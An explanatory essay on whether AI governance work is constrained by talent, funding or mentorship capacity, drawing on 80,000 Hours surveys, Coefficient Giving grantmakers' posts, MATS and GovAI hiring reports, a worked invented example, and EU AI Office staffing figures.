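# Whether AI governance is short of talent, money or mentors

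## What it means to be short of talent, money or mentors

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Some people research questions such as what a rule for the most capable AI models should require, whether a legislature would pass it and how a regulator could enforce it. Others do governance work in governments or in the companies that the rules cover. AI governance is part of the wider field of AI safety, which aims to reduce severe risks from AI and also includes technical researchers who study the AI systems themselves.

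Since about 2020, the people who fund, staff and advise AI governance have disagreed about what limits its growth. Some say it has too few able people, some say too little money, and some say too few experienced people to manage and train newcomers. The answer matters to people choosing careers, because the field needs more of them to train as researchers if it is short of researchers, but might gain more from their donations if it is short of money.

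### Who does the work and who pays for it

Newcomers hear most about employers that are think tanks or research nonprofits. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several, including the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training organisation. In summer 2026 GovAI advertised for research fellows on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, offering £84,000 to £103,500 in London or $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington.

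Governments employ people with formal powers, while think tanks can only try to influence those people. *The US AI policy landscape*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. Think tanks can still have a lot of influence. CSET's researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and later testified to Congress on the subject. AI companies also hire governance researchers to work on how the companies handle risk.

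Governments and companies pay their own staff, but the nonprofits rely heavily on philanthropy. The dominant donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the grant platform Manifund, estimates Coefficient Giving's funding at $400 million in 2025, over 70% of the total for all the funders listed, and $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes next with $60 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026. Many of these numbers are best guesses, some money may be counted twice, and they cover AI safety as a whole with no separate figure for governance. Coefficient Giving does fund governance specifically, and its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for training and mentorship programmes as well as research. It is also the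 main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose surveys and articles started much of the argument described below.

### Three shortages in one invented organisation

An employer with a talent constraint has money and a vacancy but cannot find anyone who meets its standard and will accept the pay it offers. An employer with a funding constraint knows of people and projects worth paying for but lacks the money. Mentorship capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced staff can supervise, manage and train without loss of quality. An employer with no mentorship capacity left turns away good applicants it could afford to pay. Each of these shortages depends heavily on the hiring bar, the minimum standard below which an employer leaves a post empty.

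Consider an invented AI governance institute. It has four supervisors, each of whom can train three junior researchers. It has money for 20 juniors, and 40 applicants clear its bar. The number it can hire is the smallest of the three limits:

hires = min(3 × supervisors, juniors the budget covers, applicants above the bar) = min(12, 20, 40) = 12

A donor who offered ten more salaries would add nobody, and neither would another 40 good applicants. A fifth supervisor would add three juniors. Supervision is the binding constraint here, meaning the input of which a little more would add output now, while more of the others would add little or nothing. If the budget or the bar changes, so does the binding constraint:

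| Invented case | Supervised places | Juniors the budget covers | Applicants above the bar | Hires | What would add hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 | One more supervisor adds 3 |
| Smaller budget | 12 | 10 | 40 | 10 | One more salary adds 1 |
| Higher bar | 12 | 20 | 8 | 8 | One more able applicant adds 1 |

In the original case, however, the institute has eight junior salaries it cannot use. Suppose a supervisor costs as much as two juniors. If the institute hires a fifth supervisor, it has places for 15 juniors and money for 18, so it takes 15. With a sixth, it has places for 18 and money for 16, so it takes 16, and money becomes the binding constraint. A seventh would leave money for only 14.

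An institute that could do this would presumably have done it already. It may still have four supervisors because it knows of nobody else who can do the job. In that case, its shortage of mentoring is a shortage of senior talent, meaning people who can set a direction, work without supervision and manage others. Pay could also be the reason. Suppose the only suitable candidate wants a salary equal to four junior salaries. The institute could afford that hire, since it would have money left for 16 juniors and places for 15. But if fairness requires it to raise its four existing supervisors to the same salary, the raises cost eight more junior salaries. It could then afford only eight juniors, four fewer than it has now.

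So the institute keeps four supervisors and an unspent budget. Its director could truthfully make any or all of three claims: the institute lacks mentors, it lacks senior candidates at the pay it offers, or it lacks the money to pay what senior candidates cost.

Raising pay to attract a new hire can be expensive because existing staff's pay may have to rise to match. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises all pay by 10% to attract one more person, and so spends about two salaries to add that person. Higher pay may also attract few extra candidates if the suitable ones care mostly about other things.

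### The value of one more unit

Because one shortage can turn into another, a constraint is better judged by how much one more salary, able applicant or supervisor would add now. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which popularised the talent side of the argument, calls a cause constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. The definition applies to one type of talent at a time, and the answer can differ by role. The invented institute, for example, is short of supervisors while it turns away 28 juniors who met its standard.

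The same article adds that money and talent can always be converted into each other at some rate. In a talent-constrained cause the rate is poor, because employers would have to offer unusually high salaries or wait a long time for people to train. Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, drew out the consequence five years later in the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), saying that the less time there is, the more the values of different resources can diverge.

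The answer can therefore also change from year to year, because money can arrive much faster than experienced supervisors can. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Many employees, who may also become large donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It is unknown how much of this money will reach AI governance, but a large inflow could make supervision scarcer relative to money even if the number of supervisors grew.

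The invented institute is unrealistic in that its inputs combine in fixed proportions, so usually only one of them matters at a time. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, made the same objection to talk of "constraints". The slowest machine in a factory sets its output, but in AI safety, the commenter argued, more money and more people each get more work done, and one more unit of either could be worth nearly the same. These values should tend to converge, because funders watch the balance and move money between training new people and paying for work directly.

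Another commenter replied that the same mathematics covers both situations. For each input, one can calculate how much total output would rise if that input's limit were slightly looser, which optimisation theorists call a dual variable. In the factory, this value is zero for every machine except the slowest. Elsewhere, several inputs can have values above zero, and one can still ask which is highest. This seems right, but it does not support the stronger claims. Someone who says that talent is the constraint needs evidence that adding one more able person would raise output much more than spending the same money in other ways. Evidence that able people are useful is not enough. The convergence argument also has a weakness, because funders can even out the values only as fast as money can produce the scarce input.

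The same discussion, which covered careers in policy as well as AI research, included a real example of the institute's puzzle. One participant argued that the field is short of people, because ten times as many researchers as good as the best 20 in safety would make a huge difference. Another replied that nobody knows in advance who the best 20 will be. Finding out may take five or even ten years of paid work by many candidates, and funders do not pay for that. On this view, the shortage of top researchers results from a shortage of money.

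### How the dispute began

The argument started in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many early members planned to take well-paid jobs and donate much of their income. In the 2015 article, 80,000 Hours urged more of them to do the work themselves rather than fund it. It gave AI safety research as one example, because several large funders wanted to pay for it but did not think there were enough capable researchers.

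Surveys soon quantified the claim. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, mostly senior staff of effective altruist organisations, about hiring and money. They rated their organisations 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. They also estimated that doubling their quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let them do 49% more good, compared with 28% for doubling their funding (averages weighted by organisation size). In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 respondents gave ratings of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding.

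Neither survey measured AI governance. The respondents worked for charity evaluators, animal welfare groups, organisations that promote effective altruism, and research institutes concerned with AI. The most relevant question was about skills. In both years, 23 people said the movement as a whole needed government and policy experts, more than chose almost anything else, but only six people in the first year and seven in the second said their own organisation needed them. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted these experts to join governments, join existing policy organisations or found new ones. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Many people probably answered quickly, and a score of 2.5 does not show how the value of one more hire compares with the cost. Doubling the applicant pool might also cost a very different amount from doubling the budget.

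In the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours asked why organisations with money did not raise salaries. One respondent guessed that a 50% rise would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Another thought that there were people who could eventually do the work, and that the real difficulty was "coming to trust and train people".

More than a hundred applicants for Open Philanthropy's general research jobs in 2018 had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims, according to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Open Philanthropy gave 12 people a three-month trial and hired five applicants in all. Staff usually could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and they lacked the training materials and examples of finished work that newcomers needed. These were not AI governance posts, but the case shows that an employer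 with ample money and many good applicants can still hire very few.

80,000 Hours backed away from the phrase "talent constrained" in 2018. It clarified that fields lack specific skills, and that an organisation can be short of people, money, both or neither, for instance if it is limited by management. The needs it listed for AI included policy experts able to work in influential government positions, a much narrower group than talented people in general. According to Koehler and colleagues, by 2020 Todd was describing three stages in the history of effective altruism: first a shortage of money, then of talented people, and most recently of specialist skills and of the management and organisational capacity to train people.

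In the February 2021 forum post *Followup to Dealing with Network Constraints*, Raemon guessed that management was the movement's biggest bottleneck, with mentorship a close second. Raemon argued that the best mentors were already busy with other valuable work, while people with more free time usually knew less. Raemon therefore expected capacity to grow only slowly, as trainees became mentors. The post also described a shortage of "Mysterious Old Wizards", respected people who seek out someone promising and encourage them to be more ambitious, which takes perhaps an hour. A reader replied that many people mentor well when a programme pairs them with someone but stop when the programme ends. If so, the shortage is partly a matching problem, which would be much easier to fix, though neither Raemon nor the reader had data.

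Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI strategy, applied the question to AI governance in May 2023. Stein-Perlman wrote that the route into strategy, governance and forecasting jobs had never been strong and now looked especially weak, because several organisations had announced no summer research programme that year and there were few job openings. Technical researchers were better served because they had MATS, a training programme that in late 2025 interviewed 23 employers, research leads and funders about hiring. Stein-Perlman was unsure what caused the gap but attributed it partly to funding and mentorship, and mostly to organisations not prioritising early-career people and nobody being responsible for noticing the gap.

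Some commenters were less pessimistic. An employee of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, said a new governance course would open within a week, and others pointed to fellowships in Washington and Brussels. One commenter saw money as the critical obstacle and proposed asking OpenAI for $1 million to employ ten researchers for a year. Another objected that OpenAI had a conflict of interest over AI regulation. Another commenter agreed that there was a gap and wondered whether funders were prioritizing this work too little or receiving too few strong proposals.

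## What funders say limits their grants

Luke Muehlhauser leads the team that makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. In 2021, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, he wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the team had struggled since about 2015 to give away money as fast as it wanted. The team funded only projects above a threshold of expected benefit per dollar, and preferred to save the remaining money or spend it on another cause. He gave three reasons why so few AI governance projects met the threshold.

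One limit on Open Philanthropy's AI grants was a lack of people who shared its aims and could do the work. It chose these grants from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to how today's decisions affect the distant future. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that even fewer had the skills for AI governance. Most of the team's grants therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

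Such people could still have done useful work if the funder had known what to ask for. But it did not know which intermediate goals to pursue, meaning changes in policy or practice that would make a good outcome more likely. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people, and they agreed on very little, not even on whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Research might have settled some of these questions, but they were hard to hand to outsiders, because people who did not share the funder's concern with the far future would often approach them differently.

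The lack of agreement on goals is a separate problem from a shortage of talent, money or mentors. Open Philanthropy had money, and if it had settled on a few goals, it could have paid more of the many able policy experts who were not longtermists to pursue them. The supply of fundable people would then have grown without anyone new entering the field. Adding researchers to work on the disagreement was less certain to help. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had worked on it for years, and he was not sure they had made things much clearer.

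Since nobody knew which policies to push for, Muehlhauser suggested that people build credibility and experience they could use later, for example in a government or a leading AI company. He guessed that if a critical period for AI decisions came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone who took this advice in 2021 now has about five years of experience. A newcomer may have less time to prepare, since by 2026 he was writing that his team expected advanced AI sooner than it had before.

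In late 2023 Julian Hazell, then a member of the team, wrote *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, which listed twelve kinds of people the funder hoped to attract (Hazell 2023). The list was based partly on conversations with AI governance experts. It included chip engineers, information security specialists, lawyers, and people with at least ten years' experience and strong management skills who wanted to move into policy. The list is now mainly of historical interest, and it did not rank these needs against each other or against the need for money.

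### Too few people to give the money away

By 2026 Muehlhauser was emphasising a shortage of grantmakers instead. These are the people who investigate projects and recommend which of them a funder should pay for. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which he posted in May under the username lukeprog, he wrote that his employer, Coefficient Giving, needed more of them. It expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year from one partner, Good Ventures, and more from dozens of other funders it advised. A new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. Yet hiring rounds routinely closed with fewer hires than planned, and each unfilled position usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. These figures cover AI safety as a whole, including technical research.

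Active grantmaking, in which grantmakers identify a missing project and recruit a founder for it, takes much more staff time than judging applications or renewing earlier grants. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving closed its request for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. Founders are also scarce, but Muehlhauser argued that grantmakers can find more by searching longer and outside their own networks.

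Hazell (2026) had made a similar case in March in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, just after leaving Coefficient Giving. He estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million of it. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar for funding wait too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

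Hazell also acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. One reason is that funders are cautious about whom they trust to make grants. A manager can review a researcher's paper before anyone outside sees it, but cannot check a grantmaker's judgement about a large grant as quickly.

### Why good organisations still lack money

Good organisations still lack money, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied to Muehlhauser by naming five that could each put another $10 million to good use. They included METR, which evaluates AI models, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Alexander had sometimes helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to use this quick method if it works, and that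 the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser did not discuss the five organisations individually, and another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them. He gave four reasons why an organisation that he rated highly might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer.
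- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It only recently became able to use more, and staff cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The first is a shortage of money, though not of Coefficient Giving's money, and the second depends on where the funder sets its standard. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly does. That answer is reasonable for new projects but less convincing for a well-known organisation waiting for more money, because a funder could give a modest increase after a brief check.

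One commenter, Buhl, asked why funders don't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more investigators. Hazell answered that his impression was that funders were already less demanding than a year earlier. Another commenter noted that faster decisions would not remove all the work, because legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. Still, part of the shortage of grantmakers results from how much checking the funder wants.

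Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Abramovitch estimated that the field had roughly 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, which seems a light load, especially as many grants are renewals. Some of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants.

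A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing, because what matters is how many more people could be working in the field if someone found and funded them. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and answered that if a funder has more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves. The ratio suggests that looking after existing grantees should not take up all the grantmakers' time. But it cannot show what one more grantmaker would add, because that depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects that would not otherwise exist.

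### 1,500 applicants and too few hires

Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications. According to a rejection letter for the same roles, which a commenter quoted in June, over 1,500 people had applied. The commenter concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

The two statements are compatible if most applicants fell below the hiring bar. According to the letter, successful candidates stood out for earlier involvement with AI safety or a related field, their ideas for projects and their performance on a short assignment. Some applicants may also have wanted the biosecurity jobs in the same round. But the letter does show that the number of people willing to do the work was not the limit.

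Commenters asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire the next-best candidates. Muehlhauser replied that it leaves a post empty when nobody meets its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce. He also said generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named four colleagues who had done well in them. (A commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.) But his team can take on only so many recent graduates before it needs more experienced managers.

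So the shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of people to manage them, as in the invented institute described earlier. One commenter suggested hiring more managers, but Hazell had already told Alexander in April that the hardest people to find were those focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who could manage others and build teams. Another commenter, Peter Slattery, proposed letting more people start with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who chose well. This would test candidates on real decisions at low cost, although someone would still have to assess the results.

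### Whether active grantmaking works

Aaron Scher asked when a funder would ever say that it did not need more grantmakers. To answer this, Scher considered four situations, which differ in how much money there is and how many strong applicants want it:

| | Much money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Existing staff can fund most of them, though more staff would help to avoid harmful grants | Staff must choose carefully, but a small number can do it |
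| Few strong applicants | Unclear: staff could do other work, or look for founders | Staff should do other work or raise money |

Scher thought the field had a lot of money and few strong applicants. If so, hiring people to read applications would achieve little, and the case for more grantmakers depends on active grantmaking. Scher expected this to be very hard and wanted much more evidence that it worked.

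An earlier comment by Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, partly supports Scher's account. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants, but said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. His comment did not cover governance, where Hazell remembered promising proposals going to waste.

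There is little public evidence on active grantmaking. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no figures, and Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive cases were too sensitive to describe. One success he could describe was MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a good argument for small, early grants. But students had already started the project, so it is little evidence of whether a funder can think of an organisation and find someone to run it.

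Buhl, who had done some work on starting new organisations, doubted that getting others to found them was usually the best use of a talented person's time, because a vision is hard to pass on and anyone good enough to carry it out is probably busy with something just as valuable. In Buhl's experience, founding one organisation yourself usually achieves more than persuading others to found two. Hazell partly agreed, writing that founding and expanding ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

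### Work for which money is still short

Open Philanthropy, which says it has too few staff, has also said that the field needs more money. In its 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the field had a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" and that many promising projects remained underfunded. They promised a further essay on why the field urgently needed new donors. Both statements can be true, but the emphasis changes with the audience. Muehlhauser was recruiting staff, while Berger and Oehlsen were leading up to an appeal for donors.

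Money is short partly because so much of it comes from Coefficient Giving. Organisations that want to be independent of this funder have to compete for a much smaller amount, and those it turns down have few alternatives. A refusal may also have nothing to do with a project's quality. Hazell noted that donors sometimes have firm preferences against projects their grantmakers would like to support, though he had rarely found this a serious problem.

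Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy in the United States. In response to criticism, Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars for this work and that the real difficulty was finding good projects. A critic replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discourages people from starting such projects, so Open Philanthropy never meets most of those who could run them. If the critic is right, Open Philanthropy may mistake a shortage of money for a shortage of people.

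The longest public complaint about money came from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress. His seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that it should have more advocates than researchers. By advocates he meant people who try to persuade politicians to adopt policies.

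In the fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe answered three reasons for waiting. The first was that nobody yet knows which policies would help, but he noted that even Muehlhauser had moved from uncertainty in 2021 to tentative support for some policies in 2023. The second was that the field has not learned to lobby well, to which he replied that advocates learn by practising. The third was that the field has too few senior political people, and he argued that money could solve much of this problem. Headhunters charge about 20% of a new employee's salary, and experienced political staff with families and mortgages are more likely to join if funding is secure for several years. His own group had taken a year to hire its ten-person team because its budget was small and uncertain.

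Readers raised two objections. One said that advocates' work with the Biden administration had by itself turned Republicans against ideas that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was weak and recommended seeking support from both parties. Another reader said that people who are good at AI research are rarely good at advocacy, so they can't simply switch between the two, but withdrew the objection on learning that Green-Lowe was comparing advocates with governance researchers. Policy researchers may still not make good lobbyists. Green-Lowe himself relied on colleagues with long experience in Congress, and such people would take time to find.

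Green-Lowe had a stake in the question, since the series began with an appeal for donations to the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Open Philanthropy had refused to fund the center, citing doubts about its political skills and lobbying record, but it also said in the refusal that donors' money was scarce for this type of organisation. US donors cannot deduct gifts to the kind of nonprofit that is free to lobby extensively, and many foundations cannot give to one. Lobbying groups can therefore be short of money while Coefficient Giving has more than it can spend on other work.

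### New money from Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could make the field less dependent on one funder. According to Pollard, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, in addition to the founders' pledges. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, that leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount people intend to give to charity. If 3% of that went to AI safety, it would be more than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to grant from Good Ventures in 2026.

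The money is far from certain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders' pledges are not binding and that the value of the donations depends on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic will match employees' donations by up to three to one, but only if employees choose to give. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some of the money. Nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall, so the sale has probably affected their plans more than their budgets so far.

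If much of the money arrives, it could help organisations that Coefficient Giving does not fund, especially if the new donors have different preferences. But groups that scrutinise AI companies may hesitate to accept it. The new donors will also need advice on where to give, and Hazell was already worried in April that the money available for AI safety was growing faster than the number of grantmakers.

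### How much weight to give a funder's account

Funders know things outsiders can't see, such as how much money they have left, which posts they failed to fill and which proposals nobody had time to read. Muehlhauser and Hazell are therefore credible when they say that Coefficient Giving has been unable to spend as much as it would like without lowering its standards. This limits the whole field, because so much of the field's money passes through Coefficient Giving's staff.

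Funders are less able to say whether the world lacks suitable people. A funder meets those who apply and those its staff already know, and its past choices affect who applies. Its thresholds for grants and hiring also determine how many projects and candidates it considers good enough, and outsiders cannot check whether those thresholds are sensible. Muehlhauser's 2026 post was also a job advertisement, which gave him a reason to stress the value of the job, even if he was sincere.

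Coefficient Giving could make its case much easier to judge by publishing how many grantmakers it tried to hire and how many it hired, how much grant money was delayed by a lack of staff, and how the projects it initiated compare with those that came from applications. Without this information, an outsider can accept that more grantmakers would be useful but cannot tell whether an able person would do more good as a grantmaker, a founder or an advocate.

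## What employers say they cannot find

Few employers in AI governance have published information about which jobs they advertised, who applied or why they turned people down. In late April 2026 Weronika Zurek, a newcomer to the field, gathered all the posts and documents on AI safety hiring she could find from roughly the previous three years. She wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) that the most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want was still a 2023 post by Sam Clarke.

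Clarke interviewed a few people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could turn strategy into concrete policy proposals for governments or AI companies. Demand was high because opportunities to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent. Few people could do the work, partly because it requires both judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out exactly what people inside an institution would have to do to carry it out.

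Clarke also learned that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had recently hired a research manager, and that the lack of one had previously held back its growth. This is only one case, but it clearly shows a shortage of supervision.

### From policy researchers to managers

Later studies put more emphasis on managers. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reported answers from 38 people who run organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. They struggled to find good chiefs of staff, who take on some of a leader's work, and people with policy experience. Mandarin speakers were also hard to find, as were European citizens with "context", the employers' word for prior knowledge of AI risk and of the organisations that work on it. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many of the 38 worked on governance or how many gave each answer.

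MATS Research held 23 interviews in late 2025, most of them about technical AI safety and a minority about governance. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gave one reason in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which concerns the technical field. He said research managers need management experience and some familiarity with the research, but people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

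BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covers employers in technical research, policy and communications, but does not give the share that work in policy. The employers most wanted people who care about AI risk and can lead work independently. Their ideal policy lead would have worked directly with government, know many people there and have a record of turning technical research into clear memos.

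The hardest posts to fill are in senior management and operations, including chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and senior programme managers, according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a July 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours. The review relies on interviews and two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours (presumably the one described above) and one by a grantmaker. One expert said good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job.

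GovAI's statements are the most relevant because they concern governance specifically. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) described an "urgent demand" for people who do work other than research. Later in 2026, GovAI wrote in *Talent Program Manager*, an advertisement for a job on its training team, that experienced people are much of what the field needs most, such as research supervisors, research managers, policy advisers, and leads for operations and communications. Such people often have the skills but lack context and a clear way into the field.

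GovAI has also spent money on the problem, which is better evidence than a survey answer. In summer 2026 it added an Applied Track to its London fellowship, a paid, supervised three-month placement. Fellows on this track do projects other than traditional research, such as organising events or designing training for policymakers. GovAI offers them £12,000 (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, 2026). Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has a similar track in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

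GovAI did fill many operations posts. Its annual report lists a new director of operations and eleven other new operations staff, and GovAI expects the larger team to let it add up to 30 more people over the coming years. But most of the eleven are specialists and assistants, and employers say senior operations staff are the hardest to find.

Demand for people who develop policy may not have fallen since 2023. Clarke surveyed governance employers, while most later studies surveyed the whole AI safety field, so the change of emphasis may partly reflect who answered. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25–50% during 2026.

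### How a shortage of supervisors shuts out juniors

MATS Research explains how a lack of senior staff can keep out able juniors even when there is money to pay them:

1. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers.
2. An organisation whose senior researchers are fully occupied cannot train newcomers.
3. It therefore hires only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own projects.
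4. Because a hiring mistake would use up scarce supervision, it relies on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague.
5. Juniors without such experience or contacts cannot get the jobs in which they would gain them, so fewer people go on to become supervisors.

When an employer has too few supervisors to mentor new hires, it sets a higher hiring bar than it otherwise would. Most applicants fall below that bar, so the employer sees the problem as a shortage of talent. With more supervisors, it could lower the bar.

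A shortage of supervisors explains why employers prefer independent people, but not why they would hire nobody else. The invented institute from earlier has 12 supervised places, money for 20 juniors and 40 applicants above its bar. Suppose eight of the 40 are nearly independent and need only a quarter of the usual supervision. The institute should hire those eight, but they would use only two places, leaving room for ten ordinary juniors. Employers might still take only independent people if they think senior staff's time is better spent on research than on training, or if they fear that a bad hire would take up far more time than planned.

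MATS also found limits other than supervision. Some large organisations could have trained more people, but internal caps on staff numbers prevented them from hiring. AI is also changing what technical employers want, because experienced engineers are better than juniors at spotting poor work by AI tools. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS did not report a similar forecast for governance.

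MATS found that the main gap in AI governance was a shortage of people who combine policy knowledge with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. People learn much of this only by working with officials, so MATS recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. GovAI already lends some of its visiting researchers to the UK's technology department and the OECD.

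If MATS is right, governance is partly short of mentors who can show people how an agency works from the inside. More research supervisors at think tanks would help people write better papers but would not teach them this. The number of placements also depends on governments, which the field does not control.

Governance organisations also need ordinary supervision. GovAI (2026) expects its experienced research fellows to mentor early-career researchers, and it advertised for a manager in Washington to look after about ten fellows at a time. This is far more than the three juniors per supervisor in the invented institute, but a research manager mainly coaches fellows and keeps projects on track, so fellows may still need an expert to judge their research.

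Around the time of the 2023 interviews, Clarke asked whether established people in AI governance should spend a few more hours a month on mentoring, and proposed a brief survey to find out how many they already spent. Clarke suspected that people mentor too little because the benefits are often delayed and hard to see. A little guidance can help a newcomer a lot, and mentors find out whether they would make good managers. Zurek's review mentions no such survey. The results would be useful, but answering Clarke's question would also require some estimate of what the mentors would otherwise have done with the time.

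### Why governments struggle to hire

Governments face further limits, most visibly in the European Union. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. It had more than 125 staff in about September 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 the responsible commissioner put the total at 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the office had made all 35 hires and nobody had left, it would have had at least 160.

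Pay and procedure explain some of the difficulty. Transformer found that recent advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which are lightly taxed but far below what AI companies pay technical staff. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Few European AI experts want to live in Brussels.

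Some of the jobs did attract interest. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the post was still empty in May 2025. In September, the office still had no lead scientific adviser and no head of its safety unit.

The EU AI Office gained new enforcement powers in August 2026, including the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its model evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The two units that enforce the Act had 71 staff between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*,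 recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites people to register for about 40 posts in those two units during 2027. The posts are for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. Contracts last one year at first and six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second EU language, work in Brussels and pass a standard test before they are hired. The Commission may postpone or cancel recruitment depending on the budget, and more applicants would not help if the EU does not pay for the posts.

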